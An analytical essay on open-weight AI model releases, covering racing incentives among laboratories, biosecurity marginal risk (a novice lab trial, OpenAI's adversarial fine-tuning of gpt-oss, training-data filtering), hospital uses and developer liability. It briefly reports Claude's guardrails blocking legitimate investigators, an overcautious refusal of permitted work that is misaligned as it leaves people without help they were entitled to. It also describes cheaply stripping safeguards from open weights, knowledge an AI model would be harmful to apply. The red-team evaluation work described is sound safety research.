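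Teams in Armstrong's game learn about a rival without receiving anything from it, but publishing work also helps the rival catch up. To illustrate Bostrom's argument with invented numbers, suppose e = 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.6. The leader's safety level is then 0.6, so the chance of disaster is 40%. If publishing its work halves the lead, its safety level falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70%.

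Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that between moderately hostile rivals, the one behind uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. An open-weight release that closed the gap could give it a reason to start using the technology.

### How much faster do racing laboratories go?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) tries to work out how much competition speeds up development and how much danger it adds. His model covers the period between an AI that automates the engineering in AI research and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory uses 5% of its computing power for safety research and divides the rest between serving customers and developing stronger models. A laboratory that devotes less computing power to stronger models reaches each dangerous stage later, but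 has learned more about safety by then. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all the laboratories.

Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard, H, which adds up the monthly risk over the whole period. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where e is now the usual mathematical constant, so an H of 1.39 means 75%. The decision to slow down depends on five quantities:

- N: the number of laboratories.
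- r: the monthly discount rate, or what a laboratory loses by getting its money a month later.
- κ (kappa): how much a head start helps. Each month ahead multiplies a laboratory's odds of beating a given rival to the commercial prize by e^κ.
- π: the prize's share of everything the laboratories stand to gain. The rest is value that each of them keeps whoever wins.
- V: the fall in cumulative hazard if all the laboratories take one month longer.

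Consider one of N equal laboratories. If it alone takes a month longer, total hazard falls by only V/N, because it runs only one of the N projects. It loses r by waiting, and its chance of the prize falls by κ(1/N)(1 − 1/N). As a share of what it expects to earn, the lost chance costs it κ(N − 1)π/N. It therefore accepts the delay only if

V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N

and multiplying by N gives

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

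Gan uses three laboratories, a discount rate r of 0.25% a month, a κ of 7.5% and a π of 0.5. The right-hand side is then 0.75% + 7.5%, which he rounds to about 8.3%. If a common rule delays all three laboratories, the delay reduces the hazard by the full V and none of them gains a head start. They would then accept any month of delay for which V is at least r, or 0.25%.

If the chance of catastrophe were 75%, a month's delay that cut cumulative hazard by 0.08 would lower that chance to about 73%, and the racing laboratories would still narrowly refuse to wait. Under the common rule, they would wait a month to lower it by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

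The table gives Gan's results for several cases.

| Case | Computing power used for research into stronger models | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing laboratories | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing laboratories | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing laboratories | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three laboratories, if head starts didn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
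| Three laboratories under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| The same rule with a delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumes that racing laboratories use half their computing power for research, and sets κ to produce that share. The results for the common rule follow from these inputs, and nobody knows whether the inputs are close to the truth.

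Gan also tries a starting risk of 25%, which the common rule reduces to 3.8%. If the starting risk is below about 11.8%, no value of κ makes the laboratories choose the assumed pace. He cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5% to 10%, although those researchers weren't asked to assume development at full speed. The benefit of delay also depends on safety research being useful. If the laboratories learned nothing about safety from the extra months, even a common rule wouldn't slow them down, because delay would only prolong their exposure to the danger.

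### Why publishing everything at once would slow the race

Gan then supposes that every laboratory immediately publishes all its findings about making models more capable. They all work from the same knowledge, so they arrive together. A laboratory that does more research brings everyone's arrival forward, so it can't get ahead, and the prize no longer gives it a reason to hurry.

That alone would leave the threshold at Nr, or 0.75%, because a laboratory that slows down by itself bears the full loss from its own delay but removes only a third of the hazard. Sharing all findings corrects this too. When one of three laboratories does less research, the common arrival date moves only a third as much as if all three had done so, and the hazard also falls by a third as much. The laboratory therefore weighs a hazard reduction of V/3 against a loss of r/3, and accepts the delay when V is at least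 r, as it would under a common rule.

Gan's conclusion seems to contradict Bostrom, who expects openness to make a race more dangerous. Bostrom and Gan both think that openness brings laboratories level with each other. But in Bostrom's account a laboratory can still overtake the others by hurrying, while in Gan's it can't, because each advance is immediately available to everyone. If both are right, the most dangerous arrangement may be one in which laboratories share enough to stay close but keep enough private to get ahead.

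Actual releases closely resemble that intermediate arrangement, because most developers that publish weights keep the training data and full training method private. A laboratory also has its model before rivals can download it. With Gan's κ, a three-month head start multiplies the laboratory's odds of beating a rival by about 1.25, which restores some of the reward for hurrying.

More importantly, Gan's result requires every laboratory to publish, but the companies with the best models keep them closed, and so do Meta and Alibaba with their strongest ones. If Moonshot publishes and OpenAI doesn't, OpenAI can read Moonshot's findings and keep its own secret. Gan doesn't calculate this case, but he does calculate what happens if only one of three laboratories slows to the common-rule pace. The other two still use 35% of their computing power for research, down from 50%, and the probability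 of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, compared with 6% if all three slow down.

Incomplete openness could still help if it made a head start less valuable. When Gan halves κ, the laboratories use about 8% of their computing power for research, the period lasts 29 months and the probability of catastrophe falls to 49%. Nobody has shown that publishing weights reduces the value of a real head start by anything like this much.

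Gan leaves out foreign laboratories, which complicate the argument. If American companies published their findings for each other, Chinese companies could read them too. The same reasoning might extend to the Chinese companies if they also published everything. Otherwise, the American companies would have given up their advantage, and their Chinese rivals could still get ahead.

Openness may also bring in more competitors. In Gan's model, when a fixed amount of hazard is divided among the laboratories, the threshold for accepting another month rises from 5.0% with two laboratories to 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. If each new laboratory instead adds its own hazard, the others may slow down when it enters, but total risk still rises in all the cases he tries, from one laboratory to five.

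Few of the people who download open weights join the AI race, however. A hospital that fine-tunes a model to read scans isn't trying to build a better model than Anthropic's, and couldn't afford to. Open weights can still produce a handful of new competitors, as when Llama helped some Chinese laboratories get started.

### Progress that rivals can't see

If two companies agree to slow down, each needs a way to know that the other has done so. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms that choose how fast to develop at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety knowledge improves at a steady speed g, less than 1. When the better model gets ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster could occur that would end both firms' profits. The firms are pacing if they keep their models level with safety knowledge.

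A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own model improves and shrinks at rate β as its rival's does. Racing also exposes both firms to a hazard, which Fudenberg and Koh summarise in one number, λ. They find that:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't keep up permanent pacing, because either would do better by racing.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, either racing or pacing can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other.
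- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing can last, but a firm would no longer race constantly against a rival that does.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. At λ = 0.9, both firms prefer pacing but could still end up racing.

Suppose each firm keeps a new model internal for a time L before releasing it. A firm can then secretly speed up and gain a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival notices. Suppose also that the hazard is a constant 0.9 whenever the models are ahead of safety knowledge, and that the discount rate is 3. Pacing forever is then worth 0.40 to a firm. Breaking the agreement is worth only 0.345 if the rival notices at once, but it becomes the better choice when L is longer than about 0.61 (in arbitrary units of time). In this middle range of hazard, pacing therefore lasts only if the firms release their models soon enough.

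This is almost the opposite of what Armstrong and his colleagues found, mainly because the teams in their model choose a safety level only once. Fudenberg and Koh's two firms watch each other and can respond, so a firm that expects to be caught has less to gain from cheating. Real laboratories also respond to each other over months and years, but there are more than two of them. An agreement would be harder to keep with ten laboratories, especially if some had never joined it.

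The openness that helps here is about a laboratory's progress and has little to do with weights. Moonshot could publish the weights of every model on launch day and still have a much stronger model inside the company. An outside evaluator working in a closed laboratory could tell rivals how far the laboratory has got without publishing any of its models. Fudenberg and Koh suggest this kind of arrangement, which would also avoid giving weights to criminals.

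### Who publishes during a race?

Companies that are behind have the most to gain from publishing. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) models a race in which each player tries to maximise its scientific progress minus that of its best rival. A player that publishes gains from outsiders' improvements and a better reputation, but its rivals also gain from its work. It publishes if its own gain is larger than its best rival's.

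Suppose three laboratories have progress scores of 100, 90 and 60. If the weakest one publishes its work, it gains 5 points from outside help and the leader gains 2 by learning from that work. The gap between them shrinks from 40 to 37, so publishing was worthwhile for the weakest laboratory. If the leader publishes instead, it also gains 5 points, but the second-place laboratory learns enough to gain 12 and reaches 102. The leader's advantage falls from 10 to 3, so it would have done better to keep its work private.

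Chinese start-ups such as Moonshot published their flagship models while trailing in the race, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI kept theirs closed, which is consistent with this theoretical model. But the model includes only scientific progress, so it leaves out commercial motives such as selling chips, and it can't be used to tell whether the race becomes more dangerous.

Bostrom's worry seems to apply less to releases by laboratories that are behind the leader. How long a leader can pause depends on how close its nearest rival is. If a laboratory in third or fourth place publishes its model, others may reach its level, but none of them immediately gets closer to the leader than the second-place laboratory already was. A release by the leader would let rivals close that gap. While the most advanced companies stay closed, open releases probably narrow the gaps in the middle of the race more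 than the gap at the front, although faster progress in the middle could reach the front later.

### An experiment with 338 people

Nearly all the results so far come from mathematical models, but *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. The 338 participants were recruited online and paired as competing technology companies. Every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

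Unsafe also paid better in every round. Players earned 1 unit each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, which the two players shared if they tied. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

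Fernández Domingos and Han announced in advance that they would compare the 60% and 90% groups. They found no significant difference in how often people in the two groups chose Unsafe, and people's general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either. The design may partly explain the first result. In a nine-round race against someone who always chooses Safe, a player in the 90% group can win the whole prize by choosing Unsafe just once, with only a 10% risk of a setback.

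The finding in the title comes from analyses the researchers hadn't planned. The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the opponent's previous move. For example, a player who is level with the opponent and chose Safe in the last round might have a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe if the opponent also chose Safe. By their estimates, the chance would be about 65% if the opponent had chosen Unsafe.

Being one step behind after both players chose Safe would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 57%. That effect was only just statistically significant, and it wasn't significant when the analysis left out each player's first-round choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, those who were behind were estimated to be a little less likely to choose Unsafe again. The data therefore don't support the claim that falling behind drives unsafe development, and Fernández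 Domingos and Han warn that the associations aren't causal.

The experiment didn't test openness, because every pair competed under the same rules and nobody could share anything. If laggards do take more risks, a release that helped them catch up might lead them to take fewer, a possible benefit that Bostrom's argument leaves out. If companies mainly copy each other's carelessness, it would matter more whether they can see each other being careful. The participants also risked only their own winnings, whereas a careless AI company can harm people who never agreed to the risk.

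### What open models do to prices, investment and release dates

Open releases spread methods, as DeepSeek's did with its mixture-of-experts designs, and this probably saved rivals time. But no one can observe how quickly rivals would have developed similar designs without DeepSeek.

The effect on profits is harder to trace. Customers spent more in total on OpenRouter during 2026 even though the average price per token fell by 83%. Competition from open-weight models surely contributed to the lower prices, but better chips and more efficient models also make tokens cheaper. The average also falls when customers switch to smaller models, even if no company cuts its prices. The figures don't separate these causes.

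There is also little sign that cheap models have left closed developers short of money, since businesses kept paying Anthropic's premium prices. Anthropic might still have grown even faster without open models. To measure any lost revenue, a researcher would need to compare what similar customers paid for closed models with and without a good open-weight alternative.

Even a clear loss of profit might not slow the race. In Gan's model, the incentive to race depends on π, the prize for winning as a share of everything at stake. When he cuts π from 50% to 25% and leaves κ unchanged, racing laboratories reduce their research from 50% of computing power to about 8%, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 49%. Open-weight models could have this effect if they reduced the winner's extra profit. If they reduced every part of the laboratories' business in the same proportion, π and the incentive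 to race would stay the same.

Open-weight models could also make the race more intense. A free model that is a few months behind the best closed one competes mainly with older and weaker products. A developer that falls back to the level of the free models has little to sell, while one at the front can still charge a premium. Total profit would be smaller, but a larger share of it would depend on being first. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all launched new flagships within ten days in November 2026, which seems at least as consistent with this as with Dean Ball's view that K3 was "decelerationist".

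Lower profits would also leave less money for computing power. Gan's model omits this effect because it assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months regardless of sales. A developer short of money might train its next model later, or it might cut safety research first, because customers notice a weaker model sooner than a missing test. No one has published data showing whether companies delay training or cut safety research when a free competitor appears.

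There is slightly better evidence that one open release prompts another. The timing of OpenAI's gpt-oss is consistent with a response to DeepSeek's R1, and Kimi K3 may have affected when Meta published Muse Glimmer. But OpenAI and Meta also had other reasons to publish, and neither company's model was at the frontier.

It is still unclear whether open releases make closed companies launch their best models earlier. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in the same month that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released their closed flagships, but those three were also competing with one another and would probably have hurried anyway. A company's internal schedules from before and after a rival's launch would be much better evidence. They would show whether the company moved its own launch earlier, and whether it saved the time by shortening safety tests or only by finishing the advertising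 sooner.

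## What does releasing weights do to public health?

A clinic can download an open-weight model and use it to care for patients, but someone else might use the same model to help make a biological weapon. Researchers have often tested how well models answer biology questions, but they have much less evidence about what people manage to do with the answers, whether they are treating patients or trying to make a weapon.

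### What a release adds to existing risk

The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds beyond what existing models, tools and information already make possible. If the yearly chance of a biological attack is p₀ without the release and p₁ with it, and an attack would do an amount of harm H, the marginal risk per year is

(p₁ − p₀) × H

A model that repeats what any virology textbook explains adds little, however alarming its answer looks.

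*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) turns this idea into a six-step method, summarised in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024). An assessor describes the threat, works out the existing risk, identifies the existing defences, looks for evidence of the risk the release would add, asks how hard that added risk would be to defend against, and states the remaining assumptions and uncertainties. The first paper applied the method to work by Gopal and colleagues, who warned in 2023 that models could help untrained people obtain pandemic viruses. Gopal's team described the threat clearly, but didn't compare the models with information already on the internet or examine how people might misuse closed models instead.

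Information is also only part of what an attacker needs. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the biologist Steph Guerra points out that an attacker would still have to get the materials, make and test the agent, and release it. Most people don't want to commit terrorism, as the researcher David Manheim says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, and the few who do rarely have the skills. Dario Amodei of Anthropic worries that a model could supply the skills a malicious person lacks.

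### A trial with 153 beginners

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI supplies that skill. In summer 2025 they gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, 39 four-hour sessions in a Massachusetts laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

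The participants attempted five tasks that stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Three of them formed the core series of steps, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus not known to cause disease. Nobody gave the participants instructions or told them which materials to use. The models were closed, but they ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, so they reasonably approximate open-weight models of the same ability.

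Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence. This gives no sign that AI helped, but nine successes are too few to rule out a benefit. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it. At the observed rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

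The AI group did better on some smaller measures. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. The researchers monitored 22 steps across the later tasks, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all five tasks, an analysis they hadn't planned before the trial. They estimated that AI multiplies a beginner's chance of success at a typical task by 1.42. If their statistical assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval) and an 85.5% probability that it is above 1. For a beginner who would otherwise have a 20% chance of success, the central estimate implies a 28% chance with AI, and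 the interval implies a range from 15% to 52%.

Multiplying the estimate by itself for every step of an attack would be a mistake. Three tasks at 1.42 each would give an increase of 2.9 times, but the researchers' estimate for the three core tasks together was 1.32, and it too was very uncertain. The AI group was less successful than the internet group at finishing the DNA assembly.

The trial was also easier than a real attack in some ways, because participants had a working laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials secretly. The Frontier Model Forum, a group of AI companies, helped pay for the trial. The researchers say their funders had no authority over the design, and they registered their main outcome in advance, which makes it harder to choose a convenient result afterwards.

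### Why newer models may help more

Models do much better on written tests than the trial suggests. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports scores on a 322-question test about virology experiments that went wrong. Experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, beginners with AI scored 28%, and recent models working alone scored 55% to 61%. The figures come from different studies, but they suggest that beginners miss much of what a model knows when they have to ask the questions and judge the answers.

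Wrong answers were part of the problem in the laboratory. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told the newspaper that the models often produced answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". An analysis of the transcripts by RAND and SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risks, also found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire. If bad advice held the participants back, more accurate models should help more.

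Models have improved since the trial. In April 2026, SecureBio found that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exceeded every human expert score on its written biology tests. People are also getting more practice with AI, and newer tools can check genetic sequences, which the earlier models often got wrong.

Some of the difficulty was manual, though, and better written instructions may not remove it. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, presumably because a video shows how to handle the equipment. Test scores overstated how much AI would help beginners in 2025 and could do so again. The trial also included no trained biologists, who are better at spotting a wrong answer and might gain more from a model. Repeating the trial with 2026 models and some experienced participants would be more informative than another written test.

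### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to estimate how dangerous others could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed a skilled attacker with millions of dollars for computing but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They fine-tuned the larger gpt-oss model to comply with harmful requests and to do as well as possible on biology tasks, then compared it with other models.

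OpenAI classes a model's biological capability as "High" if it could give beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Its closed model o3 was below that level. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and scored lower on the others. The altered model did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On SecureBio's tests, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1.

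OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that on most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. The release therefore seems to have added little to what an attacker could already download. The addition may be even smaller than the comparison suggests, because the researchers didn't fine-tune the rival models in the same way. OpenAI had an interest in a reassuring answer because it wanted to publish the model, but it did at least test a fine-tuned version. Testing only whether the original refuses dangerous questions would have shown little about what an attacker could do with it.

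Small marginal risks can compound over many releases. Suppose ten developers each publish a model that raises the chance of an attack by 10% over the previous model. Each can truthfully say that it added little, but together they have multiplied the chance by about 2.6. Wallace and colleagues make a similar point and recommend considering total risk as well as marginal risk. They also expected that even small open models might one day reach the "High" level. Their result applies to August 2025, when the best open-weight models were much weaker than Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3.

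### Biology tests of newer open models

In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's testers compared two Chinese open-weight models with closed American ones. These are the percentages of science questions that each model answered correctly:

| Model | Weights | Graduate-level science questions | Science olympiad problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 91.4 | 74.5 |
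| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 90.4 | 73.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 90.9 | 79.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 95.5 | 79.0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 92.9 | 83.0 |

The scores have standard errors of 1.5 to 3.1 points, so several of these differences could be due to chance. The questions cover physics and chemistry as well as biology, and they don't measure whether a model could help with a weapon. But the scores suggest that the open-weight models aren't far behind in general scientific knowledge. RAND's team tested a few open-weight models for biological risk and also found them "quite comparable" to frontier models.

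The models differ more in what they refuse. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models it tested. CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* covers 52 models. The most cautious model refused almost every dangerous question, while the best open-weight model refused fewer than half.

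Refusals discourage people who use a model unmodified, but people with the published weights can remove the safeguards, and RAND's team found that doing so was cheap and easy. A higher refusal rate would therefore protect more against casual misuse than against a determined attacker.

There is less public evidence about Kimi K3. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers hacking, and a model's skill at hacking is a poor predictor of its skill at laboratory work.

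A closed developer can also watch for misuse. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic banned and reported the accounts and used what it learned to improve its safeguards. The case shows that closed models attract dangerous users too, but no company would have noticed those users if they had been running a model on their own machines.

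### Leaving dangerous material out of the training

A developer can't monitor a published model, but it can try to publish one that never learned the most dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They flagged every document in the training data that contained at least two words associated with biological threats. In the strictest version, they removed all the flagged documents, which made up about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. In another version, a small classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

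The researchers measured the result with questions on related but harmless biology. A model could get 46% on the original multiple-choice test just by picking the longest answer, so they removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone and added a version in which the model didn't see the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models largely resisted 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, while earlier defences had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Their scores in unrelated subjects didn't noticeably fall.

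Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When the researchers gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models could use it. The researchers note that people who can find such a passage could also read it themselves, so the model may add little. It could add more if the passage is hard to understand and the model explains it well.

OpenAI had less success with a milder approach. It removed some hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the data it used from several biology datasets. The model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which was trained without that reduction. The two studies are compatible, since a model trained on half as many biology papers can still learn most of what the full set contains.

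It is uncertain how well strict filtering would work on the largest models. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and might infer some of the missing facts from the biology left in its training data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that filtering also failed under some conditions in Evo 2, a specialised biology model. In cybersecurity, filtering slowed the growth of Kimi's hacking ability but did not reverse it. Moonshot's filtered Kimi K3.1 Pro still beat its predecessor on the company's own hacking test, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

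Filtering may also make models less useful in medicine. O'Brien and colleagues found little loss of performance in school and college biology, but they left virology and medical genetics out of that comparison because those subjects overlap with the material they removed. Their results therefore don't show whether a filtered model would still be useful to a doctor who treats infections. A hospital could make up for some of the loss by supplying its treatment guidelines to the model, since filtered models can use information they are given.

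### Why a hospital may want its own copy

The health benefits of open weights also depend on what people already have. A hospital that can safely use a closed model gains only the advantage that its own copy of an open model has over the closed one, though for some hospitals that advantage is large.

Privacy is the most obvious reason for a hospital to use an open-weight model, since it can run its own copy and keep patients' records on its own computers. That helps only if those computers are secure, and a small clinic may protect its records less well than a large cloud company would. Hospitals can also negotiate strict privacy contracts with suppliers of closed models, although large hospitals are more likely to get them.

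Whether a hospital saves money by running its own model depends on the model's size. Suppose a hospital summarises 1,000 records a day, with 20,000 tokens in each record and 1,000 in each summary. At Moonshot's launch prices for Kimi K3, this would cost $75 a day, or about $27,000 a year. Alibaba's closed Qwen4-Max would cost less than half as much. Renting 24 chips at $3 an hour each to run its own copy of K3 day and night would cost the hospital about $630,000 a year. Running its own model would save money only if the hospital had far more work for it, or if a small model that fits on one graphics card were good enough. The hospital would also need someone who could maintain the system.

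A fixed version of a model is easier to check. Before using a model, a hospital might ask doctors to compare 500 of its summaries with the original records. At five minutes each, that takes about 42 hours. If a supplier then changes the model, the results may no longer apply and the doctors have to repeat the check. A hospital with its own copy avoids this, but the copy keeps its faults and falls behind medical knowledge, so the hospital has to decide when to update it.

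In places with unreliable internet, an open-weight model running on a clinic's laptop may be the only one that works when a patient arrives. A nurse could use it to translate instructions or find the relevant part of a treatment guideline. But models small enough for a laptop are much weaker than the best ones, and a clinic that often loses its connection may lose its electricity too. Poorer clinics are therefore likely to get the least capable models, which are useful for simple tasks but riskier for diagnosis.

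Public health researchers may also want open weights because the safeguards on closed models sometimes block legitimate work. After the attack on Hugging Face, for instance, Claude's guardrails stopped the company's investigators from studying what had happened, so they used open-weight models instead. A scientist studying a dangerous virus could have the same trouble. *BioTIER* (2026) proposes that closed models instead grade questions by how dangerous they are and give verified researchers more access. This could work well for a university laboratory, but a small institute in a poor country may find it harder to get verified.

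### From test scores to healthier patients

The science scores that worry biosecurity researchers are also good news for hospitals. If GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, is nearly as good at science as Claude Opus 4.8, a hospital may give up little by running it. But neither of CAISI's science tests involves a patient, and a model can answer hard exam questions and still miss an allergy in a long medical record.

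In the trial with beginners, models that did very well on written biology tests gave people little help in the laboratory, if any. If that is a reason to doubt the danger, it is equally a reason to doubt that high exam scores will lead to better treatment. Doctors should do better than beginners because they can recognise more of the wrong answers, though a tired doctor may not check.

Hospitals' demand for a model is only weak evidence that it helps patients, because they may adopt it before anyone has checked. A better test would randomly assign clinics an open-weight model, a closed model or no model, and compare mistakes, waiting times and patients' health. In poorer countries, the comparison should include clinics with too few doctors, because even a mediocre model might help more there than an excellent one would in a well-staffed hospital.

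### Why an average can't settle the matter

Most of the likely benefits are modest and frequent, such as an hour saved on paperwork or a drug interaction noticed in time, while the worst possible harm is rare and enormous. One way to compare them is to estimate the average number of deaths that a release prevents or causes each year.

Suppose that better care saves 1,000 lives a year and that an attack would kill five million people. Both numbers are invented. The result depends on how much the release adds to the yearly chance of an attack:

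| Added chance of an attack per year | Average deaths per year | Average lives saved or lost overall | Chance of ten years without such an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 50 | 950 saved | 99.99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 500 | 500 saved | 99.9% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 1,000 | None | 99.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 lost | 99.0% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth, and experience won't settle it soon, because ten years without an attack would be almost as likely if the last row were right as if the first were. Hospitals, however, could measure much of the benefit within a year or two. An estimate that counts only measurable effects will therefore tend to favour release, but starting from the worst imaginable attack can justify banning almost anything.

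The average effect on users can mislead in the same way. An average increase of 1.4 times could mean that everybody gains a little, or that 95% of people gain nothing while the other 5% become nine times as likely to succeed. The average is useful to a hospital deciding whether to train all its staff, but for biosecurity the few people who gain most matter more, especially if they already have some training. Hong and colleagues found no group of participants that gained much more than the others, but they could check this only in the cell-growing task.

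A developer that discovers a dangerous ability after publishing a model's weights can't get them back, whereas a hospital that finds its model unreliable can stop using it immediately. This is a good reason to wait for more evidence before releasing a model that may have crossed a dangerous threshold. But waiting also deprives some patients of better care, and nobody can identify them afterwards. Open models might also prevent a very large harm, for example by helping a laboratory develop a vaccine sooner.

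People who agreed on every estimate of the benefits and risks could still disagree about how much guaranteed benefit to give up to avoid a small chance of catastrophe. But there are options between publishing every model and publishing none. A clinic can use a small model for help with its notes and doesn't need one that can troubleshoot virology experiments. A public laboratory that does need one could get it through verified access. The hardest case is a strong general model that would help hospitals a great deal but might also help an attacker, since nobody has yet shown that filtering works on models that large.

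## Why might a developer's interest diverge from public health?

A developer usually pays for only part of the harm its model causes and collects only part of the benefit. It can therefore make money on a release that leaves the public worse off, or lose money on one that would help many patients. This can happen even if nobody at the company has bad intentions.

### The company's sum and the public's

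Let G be the money a developer gains by publishing a model's weights instead of keeping them private, and B the value of the release to everyone else. Let H be the expected harm, which is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. The developer expects to pay for a share s of that harm, through lawsuits, fines or lost customers. If it cares only about money, it publishes when

G > sH

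but the public should want it to publish when

G + B > H

The developer's gain counts in both sums, because its owners and staff are part of the public.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company worth $20 billion has a new model. Publishing it would earn the company an extra $200 million from hosting and be worth $500 million to hospitals, universities and other users. It would also add a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that does $1 trillion of damage, an expected harm of $1 billion. On average, publishing would leave the public $300 million worse off. But the company can't pay out more than it has, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $20 billion costs it only $20 million on average, so it publishes the model and expects to gain $180 million.

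The same company has an older, weaker model, and the chance of the same disaster for this model is 1 in 20,000. The company still sells access to it, so publishing the weights would cost the company $100 million, while everyone else would gain $400 million. The company keeps the weights private, although the public would be better off if it published them.

| Millions of dollars (invented) | New model | Older model |
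|---|---|---|
| Developer's gain or loss from publishing | +200 | −100 |
| Value to everyone else | +500 | +400 |
| Expected harm | −1,000 | −50 |
| Part of the harm that the developer pays for | −20 | −1 |
| Result for the developer | +180 | −101 |
| Result for the public, including the developer | −300 | +250 |

A real company would have to guess the values in this table. The chance of a disaster would be the hardest to estimate, and a company that wants to publish has a reason to underestimate it.

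### Why bankruptcy limits what a firm can lose

Shareholders in a limited company can lose what they paid for their shares, but they don't have to pay the company's debts. If victims win more in court than the company owns, it goes bankrupt and the victims share what is left. Economists call such a defendant judgment-proof. For the company in the example, a $1 trillion disaster is no worse than a $20 billion one, because either would bankrupt it.

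This changes how much risk the company will accept. With the figures for the new model, the public loses on average from the release once the chance of disaster is above about 1 in 1,400, but the company makes money until the chance reaches 1 in 100. A start-up worth $500 million, with the same $200 million to gain, would make money on average until the chance reached 40%.

A company whose losses are limited will also spend less on safety. If removing dangerous material from the new model's training data halved the chance of disaster, that would be worth $500 million to the public but only $10 million to the company. The company would therefore lose money by paying $50 million for a filter, even though the filter would be worth ten times its cost to the public.

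Most managers would be horrified to contribute to an epidemic, and they could catch the disease themselves. But a manager who gives up $180 million to avoid a small chance of disaster has to justify the loss to investors, who can't see the disaster that didn't happen.

### Lessons from tobacco and food

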